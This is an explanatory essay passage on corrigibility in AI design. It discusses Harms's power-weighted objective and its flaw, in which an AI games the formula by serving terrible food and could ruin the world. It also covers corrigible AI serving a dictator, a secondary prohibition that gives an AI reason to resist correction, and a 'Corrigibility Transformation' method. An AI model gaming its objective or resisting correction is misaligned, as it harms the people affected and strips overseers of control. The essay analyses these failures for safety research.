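The servants who read Alice's body language always bring her pizza, so she eats better with them than with any of the others. But she has no power, because her orders make no difference. The same would be true of you if the guardian's drone brought you a burrito before you asked. Counting the foods on the menu or asking Alice whether she enjoyed her dinner would not reveal this lack of power.

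To discourage the AI from changing Alice's tastes, Harms multiplied any gain in her power by how similar her likely values were to those she would have had if the AI had done nothing. He acknowledged that this goes too far. It would discourage the AI from discussing the history of philosophy with her, since she might learn something and change her mind. Readers pointed out that it would also prevent the AI from protecting her against other people's manipulation.

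Harms later found a much worse flaw. The formula compares two imagined dinners. In one, Alice orders what she likes while her body language reflects someone else's tastes. In the other, her order and her body language both reflect someone else's tastes. An AI could score very highly by obeying her whenever her order and body language disagreed, and serving the most disgusting food possible whenever they agreed, as they nearly always do in real life. An AI with power over the whole world could apply the same policy to everything people care about, and Harms concluded that the formula would reward it for ruining the universe. He recommended abandoning the formula, and described its failure as a reason to be very careful with objectives that subtract one measure of human values from another.

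He still thinks that corrigibility is a better target than human values, partly because people might be able to correct an AI that was only nearly corrigible. But he told Wiblin that the plan was "extremely dangerous", that slowing down AI development would be much wiser, and that effectively nobody was working on corrigibility full-time.

Even a perfectly corrigible AI would protect only its principals' control. If they were a dictator and his generals, it would help them keep control of it and carry out their orders, whatever those orders did to everyone else. People would then be subject to the principals instead of the AI, which Pettit would not consider an improvement. Making everyone a principal would be fairer, but the AI would need a way to combine billions of conflicting instructions. A designer might instead let a small group give the orders and forbid the AI from reducing anyone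 else's power. But that prohibition would be a second goal, and Harms's argument implies that it would give the AI a reason to resist some corrections.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) describes a method for adapting nearly any goal, rather than replacing it, so that the AI accepts changes through designated channels without performing worse. The method uses predictions of the reward the AI would get if it could prevent such changes without giving anything up. Presumably, an AI that already receives credit for this reward gains nothing by preventing the changes.

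If this works for very capable systems, designers could give a guardian AI the objective of protecting everyone's options and still change that objective later. But they would first have to notice that it needed changing, which could be hard if the AI settled every dispute and supplied most of what people knew.
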